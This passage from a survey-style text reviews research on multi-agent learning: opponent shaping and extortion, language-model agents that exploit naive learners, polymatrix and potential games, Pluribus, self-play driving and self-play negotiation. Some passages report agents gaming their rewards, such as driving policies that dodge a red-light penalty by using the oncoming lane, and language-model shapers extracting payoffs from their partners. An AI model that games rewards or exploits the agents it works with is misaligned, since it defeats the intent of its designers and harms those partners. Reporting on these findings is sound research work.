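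The inner sum measures how well things have gone for agent $i$ so far, $A^j_t$ measures how good the current action is for agent $j$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. Suppose an action has an advantage of −0.5 for agent $i$ and +1 for agent $j$, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$. If agent $i$'s advantage was +1 in each of the last two rounds, the inner sum is $0.81 + 0.9 = 1.71$ and the modified advantage is $-0.5 + 0.9 \times 1.71 = 1.04$, so training makes the helpful action more likely. If both past advantages were −1, the modified advantage is −2.04 and training makes the action less likely. Agent $i$ therefore learns to help agent $j$ only when things have gone well for agent $i$ so far.

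*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses this method to train language models to cooperate without being easy to exploit. The method still needs an estimate of what is good for the other agent. It may also be hard to reproduce, since a 2026 comparison of shaping methods excluded it after it failed the researchers' reproduction tests.

### Extortion

Shaping can lead to exploitation as well as cooperation. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), M-FOS commonly learns to exploit naive learners when it trains against them, while two M-FOS agents that train to shape each other learn to reciprocate.

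William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 how far exploitation can go, even for a player who remembers only the last round. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, such a player can force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other does. For example, suppose an extorter cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after it alone cooperated, 7/26 after it alone defected, and 0 after both defected. Its gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is then always three times its partner's gain:

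| How often the partner cooperates | Extorter's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

The partner earns the most by always cooperating, although the extorter then earns almost twice as much as the partner. A naive learner that changes its strategy to increase its own payoff therefore moves down the table, toward always cooperating.

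Two extorters of this kind do badly against each other. If $x$ and $y$ are their payoffs, then $x - 1 = 3(y - 1)$ and $y - 1 = 3(x - 1)$, and the only solution is $x = y = 1$. Each would therefore gain if both cooperated more.

### Cooperation from a mixed pool

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that this pressure can produce cooperation without a special shaping rule. Their agents play a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players earn 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other loses 1. Each agent is a neural network with memory of the whole game so far.

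Agents play half of their training games against another learning agent and half against a fixed opponent whose five probabilities of cooperating are drawn at random. They don't know which kind of opponent they face and have to infer this from its moves.

The team tested independent learning, using a standard method that adjusts the policy directly, and predictive policy improvement, which trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward. Before each move, the agent in the second method uses this network to simulate the next 15 rounds, then favours the action with the better result. Agents trained with either method learned to cooperate with other learning agents.

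The team then changed one part of the set-up at a time. In one version, agents trained only with another learning agent. In the other, they kept the mixed pool but were told at the start of each game who they were facing, through either a fixed opponent's exact action probabilities or a signal that the opponent was another learner. Both changes led to mutual defection. In the second version, this was apparently because agents that knew their opponent no longer needed to adapt during the game.

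Weis and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism in stages, mainly with predictive policy improvement:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed opponents. It learned to work out its opponent's policy during a game and play a best response, with no change to its parameters.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, because the frozen agent's adaptation could be steered towards cooperating on unfair terms.
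3. They trained two extorters against each other. Within each game, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and further training reinforced the change until they reached cooperation.

In the mixed pool, all of this happens at once. The random opponents keep agents adaptive, so other learners can extort them, and the agents' attempts to extort each other push them towards cooperation. Each agent is a naive learner within a game, where it adapts quickly, and a shaper across games, as its parameters slowly change.

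The evidence for this account is good but limited. With the standard method, the extorters in the third stage first moved towards cooperation, but depending on the random seed, some pairs later ended up defecting. The agents also played only one game, of fixed length. In theory, players who know that a game lasts exactly 100 rounds should reason backwards from the last round and defect throughout. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for such small networks to behave as if the game had no end.

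### A learned update rule

LOLA's designers worked out its update by hand. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a network to find one instead. In their system, DUOS, one network plays and another changes its policy after each match. The second network's only inputs are the agent's own policy and payoffs and the moves both players made. To train it, the team simulated lifetimes of 100 matches. DUOS played a copy of itself in 40% of these lifetimes, a naive learner in another 40%, and opponents that nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected in the rest. Later rounds of training added opponents trained to exploit it, much as policy-space response oracles add best responses to a population.

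In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 5, 1 and 0, DUOS and a naive learner both began by cooperating about half the time. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%, which gives DUOS about 4.4 points a round and the naive learner about 0.6. When Lee and colleagues replayed each lifetime with DUOS using its final policy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The naive learner's cooperation therefore depended on how DUOS changed its policy over time, not on the final policy alone.

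Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds overall and 99.8% by the end, and copies from different training runs did similarly well. However, when DUOS trained with a copy, each player's reward was the average of both players' payoffs. Its cooperation with copies is therefore partly a result of this shared reward, not only of self-interest.

In a tournament against other shaping methods, DUOS came first in the Prisoner's Dilemma and first on average over five games. In the Coin Game, it came third of five, using a rule that was almost the same as ordinary learning without shaping.

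### Shaping among language models

Language models can shape one another too. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to play repeated games. Both players learned through PPO, but the naive learner updated its parameters every 20 rounds, while the shaper updated only after every five of the naive learner's updates. The shaper's prompt included a running count of each outcome, which gave it information about how its opponent's behaviour was changing.

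The table gives average rewards per round after training:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, 90% of the naive pairs settled on hunting hare, while every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stag. Shaping helped both players because the shaper's best outcome was also the best for its partner. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector earns 4, the maximum, and the shaper earned almost that much by defecting nearly every round while its opponent cooperated. A naive learner given a count of past outcomes within each episode did not gain the same advantage, so the extra information alone does not explain the shaper's advantage.

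### Protection against shaping

These results support the objection that shaping can be used for exploitation as much as for cooperation. Garcia Segura and colleagues warn that agents which keep learning from their interactions could be vulnerable to strangers who know nothing about how they work. A learner can partly protect itself by returning to defection whenever its average payoff falls below 1, the minimum that always defecting guarantees. This would have avoided most of the loss for the naive learners, which earned about 0.6 against DUOS and about 0.10 against the language-model shaper.

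Such a floor does not stop the Press–Dyson extorter, whose partner earns 1.91 by giving in. To resist, the partner would have to refuse an unfair split even though refusing lowers its own payoff, or learn to shape the extorter in return. Training against exploiters also helps, and in matching pennies it reduced DUOS's exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144.

An agent that never adapts is harder to shape, but it also gives others no reason to reward its cooperation. In Weis and colleagues' experiments, agents that had no need to adapt during a game defected, and the adaptability that allowed extortion also led to cooperation. Designers therefore cannot make an agent both safe and cooperative simply by switching off its learning.

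The test games are also very small. In nearly all of these experiments, two players choose between two actions, and often a memory of one round is enough. In the Coin Game, which is only slightly richer, LOLA worked less well when the agents had to estimate each other's parameters, and DUOS's learned rule did no shaping at all. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, which answered each round with a single word. Agents that negotiate in ordinary language could also make promises and threats, which might make shaping easier to do, or easier to notice and resist.

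## Where self-play works outside two-player zero-sum games

In 2019 Pluribus, a program trained by self-play, beat elite professionals at six-player poker, although no theorem guaranteed that it would. Self-play has since produced strong simulated drivers and language models that negotiate better with people. These successes are the best evidence against the view that AlphaGo's method does not carry over. Part of the explanation is that some games with many players are mathematically close to a collection of two-player games.

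### Games that nearly split into two-player games

In a polymatrix game, each pair of players has its own two-player game. A player uses one policy in all of its games and adds up the results:

$$u_i(\pi) = \sum_{j \neq i} u_{ij}(\pi_i, \pi_j)$$

If all of these two-player games are zero-sum, the policies extracted from a coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium, so the loss of correlation seen in the merging example does no harm.

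That equilibrium can still be unsafe, as in Offense-Defense, a game of this kind in which player 0 lost $2\beta$. MacQueen and Wright therefore add a condition, subgame stability, which requires each pair's policies to also be close to an equilibrium of that pair's own game. Suppose no player can gain more than $\gamma$ by changing policy in any one of the two-player games. Player $i$ loses whatever an opponent gains in their game, so each opponent can take at most $\gamma$ from player $i$, and all $n-1$ opponents together can take at most $(n-1)\gamma$. In Offense-Defense, player 1 could gain $\beta$ in its game with player 0 by attacking, so $\gamma = \beta$ and the bound for player 0 is $2\beta$, the amount it lost.

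Few real games split perfectly. If the payoffs of the split game differ from the true ones by at most $\delta$, that error can enter once in the training payoff and once in the payoff against new opponents, so

$$\text{vulnerability} \le (n-1)\gamma + 2\delta$$

The split only has to fit the policies that self-play can produce. MacQueen and Wright show this with a game called Bad Card, in which a dealer gives one of three players a bad card. That player can fold, which ends the game, or stay in, and then the other two each choose whether to fold. The player with the bad card wins only if both others fold. The game has no exact split, because the effects of the two folds would have to add up, and since one fold alone changes nothing for this player, two would change nothing either. But players never gain by folding a good card, and once learners stop doing it, the rest of the game splits exactly.

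To see whether a more realistic game comes close, they trained policies for a three-player version of Leduc poker with 900 self-play runs of CFR+, each with a different random start. They divided the runs into 30 groups and searched for each group's best split. On average $\delta$ was 0.009 and $\gamma$ was 0.004, which gives a bound of $2 \times 0.004 + 2 \times 0.009 = 0.026$. When they paired policies from different runs, the bounds were about 2.5 times the largest loss they found. In a toy version of Hanabi, where self-play policies do badly with partners they did not train with, $\delta$ and $\gamma$ were much higher.

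The Leduc result covers only opponents also trained with CFR+. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that good players of Texas hold'em, human or artificial, also keep to a part of the game that nearly splits, but the game is too large for them to check.

### Potential games

Independent learning has a favourable class of its own. In a potential game, a single function $\Phi$ tracks every player's incentives. If player $i$ switches from action $b$ to action $c$ while the others keep playing $a_{-i}$, the change in $\Phi$ equals the change in that player's payoff:

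$$\Phi(c, a_{-i}) - \Phi(b, a_{-i}) = u_i(c, a_{-i}) - u_i(b, a_{-i})$$

Traffic is the standard example. Three drivers choose between a highway, which takes 10 minutes per car on it, and a side road, which takes 5 minutes plus 10 per car. The potential is the sum, over both roads, of the travel times for one car, two cars and so on, up to the number of cars on that road. Drivers want to lower it because it measures time.

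| Cars on highway | Cars on side road | Highway time | Side road time | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 30 | – | 60 |
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 15 | 45 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 0 | 3 | – | 35 | 75 |

If all three start on the highway and one moves to the side road, that driver saves 15 minutes and the potential falls by 15. Each driver who switches to save time lowers the potential, so drivers who switch one at a time must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium. If all three switch at once, they can alternate between the roads forever. Learners that change their policies in small steps avoid this, because each one's best direction also improves the shared potential.

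Common-payoff games are potential games too, with the shared payoff as the potential. This is why the learners in the climbing game moved from 5 to 6 to 7 without cycling, but they still stopped short of the best payoff of 11. In the stag hunt, the potential is 0 when both hunt stag, −1 when they differ and 2 when both hunt hare, so it is highest at the worse equilibrium. The noisy hunters climbed this potential, and their long-run shares are proportional to $\exp(\Phi/0.5)$, which favours hare over stag by about 55 to 1.

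The two friends choosing between cafés are also playing a potential game, but separate pairs of learners can still settle on different cafés. A potential removes the endless cycling that non-stationarity can cause, but it does not help agents choose the best equilibrium or coordinate with partners they did not train with.

### Pluribus

In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) aimed to build a program that consistently beats strong humans at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. They did not try to compute an equilibrium because, as with the two cafés, if each player finds an equilibrium separately, their combined strategies may not form one.

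Pluribus first computes a policy, called the blueprint, for the whole game by playing against copies of itself using a form of CFR. To make the computation manageable, it considers only a few bet sizes and treats similar hands as identical. The computation took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices.

The blueprint is coarse, so Pluribus follows it mainly in the first of the four betting rounds and searches for a better policy after that. Because cards are hidden, the positions where this search stops have no fixed values. Pluribus handles this by letting every player, itself included, choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand: the blueprint, or one of three versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. If the search settled on a predictable policy, an opponent could switch to the continuation that punishes it, so the search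 favours balanced play. ReBeL later dealt with the lack of fixed values by evaluating beliefs instead.

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus against 15 professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. Thirteen of them played 10,000 hands against one copy of Pluribus, five at a time. After a correction to reduce the effect of luck, Pluribus won 0.048 big blinds a hand, with a standard error of 0.025. Brown and Sandholm call this a very high win rate at this level. The other two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies and lost an average of 0.032 big blinds a hand, with a standard error of 0.015. Both results were statistically significant on the one-sided test Brown and Sandholm used, though the first was less than two standard errors above zero.

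Search during play was probably essential. Brown and Sandholm call their limited-depth search the most important improvement behind six-player poker, and estimate that it cut the computing resources needed by a factor of at least 100,000. They did not measure how much each part added to the win rate, because experiments with humans were too expensive.

The rules of poker also helped. Player 0 did badly in Offense-Defense because the other two players attacked it together, but poker forbids collusion, and Brown and Sandholm told the professionals not to collude. The copies of Pluribus did not know who their opponents were, so they could not team up against the human either. In Diplomacy, where alliances are central, DORA did badly among players it had not trained with.

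The professionals knew which player was Pluribus, and it never adapted to them, so over 12 days they had some chance to find a weakness.

### Driving without human examples

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train a driving policy at Apple with no human driving data. Driving should be hard for self-play because it is a mixed-motive problem with many participants and depends on conventions. In their simulator, Gigaflow, a single network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each simulated world. One training run covers 1.6 billion km and takes under ten days on a machine with eight GPUs.

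The simulator randomly stretches, skews and mirrors its eight maps. Each agent earns rewards for reaching its goal and keeping to its lane, and penalties for collisions, running red lights and similar faults. The weights on these are random, so some drivers are cautious, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. An agent sees only its own weights, so it has to cope with drivers whose habits it can't predict. This variety serves the same purpose as a varied population of partners in Overcooked, although there is only one network.

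Without further training, the policy beat the best specialised programs on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks. The last two use maps and situations recorded from real traffic. The policy collided in 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of these collisions avoidable.

These tests involve less human behaviour than they appear to. In both nuPlan and Waymax, a simple rule for following the car ahead controls the other vehicles. In Waymax they also follow the paths that human drivers took, but they can't negotiate a merge as a person would. The scenarios in both last only 8 to 14 seconds. The policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, but in that test it drove among copies of itself.

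Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they want to use the result. Their better policy collided in 2.2% of Waymax scenarios, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow's. Their policy also had about a tenth as many parameters and trained on 57 years of simulated driving instead of 9,500, so the comparison doesn't show which of Gigaflow's features mattered most.

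Their study of traffic rules is more revealing. They did not penalise agents for crossing a stop line, because most such lines in Tartu mean "give way" and a driver need not stop at an empty junction. They set up 63 situations in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. The cars never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop lines changed the result in only one case. The agents had learned to coordinate while ignoring the rule that human drivers use.

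Some policies also avoided the red-light penalty by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane. When they overtook a car and met oncoming traffic, both vehicles sometimes braked and stayed stopped, since neither the policy nor the rule-based car would resolve the standoff. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

Self-play agents develop their own conventions for behaviour the reward doesn't cover, such as who has priority at a junction. They have fewer conventions to choose between when the reward does cover a behaviour, such as staying in lane. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that the conventions agents develop can be effective but "alien" to people. They therefore give agents a simple reward for reaching the goal safely and, much like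 the human anchor in Diplomacy, a penalty for departing from human driving. Thirty minutes of recorded driving were enough, and training took 15 hours on one consumer GPU.

Self-play may not be the main reason for Gigaflow's robustness. *TerraZero* (2026), another driving project, credits that robustness to self-play combined with randomised conditions, and notes that the traffic becomes more competent as the learner does. But when *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy trained among copies of itself with one trained among recorded and rule-based cars, the two performed about equally on six tests, even though the self-play version had twice as many training updates. If the tests also use mostly rule-based traffic, training against it may be as useful as training against copies.

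### Negotiating with people

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tested self-play in a setting where the agent really does meet people afterwards. Two players exchange messages about how to divide some books, hats and balls, which each values differently and privately. Each then submits a proposal, and if the proposals don't match, nobody gets anything. If the items are worth $X$ to one player and $Y$ to the other, the first player's reward is

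$$R_1 = X + \lambda Y$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the game is cooperative, with $\lambda = 0$ each player cares only about its own items, and with $\lambda = -1$ the game is zero-sum.

The training was simple. Two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games, Liao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the dialogues with above-average scores, and they repeated this ten times. They also collected 1,175 dialogues between models and paid online workers. An efficient deal in the table is one where neither player could do better without the other doing worse:

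| Game | Partner | Score before | Score after | Games with an efficient deal, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Copy | 0.7 | 12.1 | 5.8% | 89.6% |
| Cooperative | Person | 4.6 | 11.6 | 16.3% | 38.0% |
| Each for itself | Copy | 0.4 | 5.8 | 2.2% | 46.0% |
| Each for itself | Person | 0.8 | 4.9 | 8.9% | 49.0% |

Self-play clearly helped the model play with people, which contradicts a simple reading of the Hanabi and Overcooked results. But in the cooperative game, two copies of the model still found an efficient deal more than twice as often as the model and a person did. Scores with people peaked at 11.6 and began to fall before the tenth round, so further self-play was making the model a worse partner.

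Most of the improvement came from learning to play the game at all. Before training, GPT-3.5 reached an agreement with its copy in only 6.8% of games, often because it invented items or contradicted itself. After training, the rate was above 90% in both games. When Liao and colleagues looked only at games with people that ended in agreement, scores in the each-for-itself game no longer rose with training. The model had learned to follow the rules and keep its proposals consistent, but not to bargain better. These skills benefit any partner, so they carry over in a way that a private code would not.

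Self-play worked worst in the zero-sum version. The model learned to reach agreements with its copy but did not improve against GPT-4. AlphaGo's guarantee applies to this version but is very weak, because either player can make both score 0 by refusing every deal. The value of the game is therefore 0, which a player can secure without learning to negotiate.

To explain the gains in the other two games, Liao and colleagues suggest that self-play with a model trained on human text may resemble training with a population, since the model can imitate many kinds of people. They also suggest that ten rounds may be too few for the model to overfit to its copy.

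### Opponents as a source of practice

Self-play doesn't need to teach a model to coordinate with other agents if the model will later be used on tasks it does alone. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had a language model play tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple trading game against itself, then tested it on eight benchmarks, mostly of mathematics and science questions. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the score only to 39.7%.

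Playing against a copy of itself helped the model because the copy improved along with it. Against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the model's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5% as it found weaknesses to exploit, but its reasoning improved less than in self-play. Against a recent version of itself, it always won about half its games, so the games stayed difficult. The rules also prevented either player from winning by setting pointless problems, such as the 30-digit multiplications in Brown's example.

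All three games are two-player and zero-sum, so Liu and colleagues stayed within AlphaGo's class of games during training but used them for a different purpose. It doesn't matter whether the model's poker policy is exploitable if nobody will play poker against it. The gains were much smaller for models that already had more training: 2.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.4 for a model that had already trained on reasoning tasks. Self-play may partly have brought out skills that other training would also have brought out.

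### The conditions behind the successes

Pluribus, the driving policies and the negotiating models were all meant for opponents or partners they had not trained with. In each case, something other than self-play already limited how much an unfamiliar opponent or partner could disrupt the policy. Poker rules forbid alliances, lane markings and rewards guide a driver's position, and GPT-3.5 shared a language with the people it bargained with. Where nothing determined a choice in advance, as with priority at the junctions in Tartu, the agents chose in a way that people would not expect.

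Designers can check part of this before using a policy through cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. A large drop in score would show that the game still leaves arbitrary choices open. A small drop would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because runs with the same method and reward may make the same mistake. For example, the agents in Tartu might all learn the same wrong priority rule.

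The tests also used professionals, rule-based cars and online workers, none of whom had trained specifically to exploit the finished policy, unlike the adversary used against KataGo. The self-play agents did not have to maintain a relationship with a partner that was learning from them. Pluribus played a fixed policy, most of the driving scenarios lasted seconds, and each negotiation ended with a single deal.
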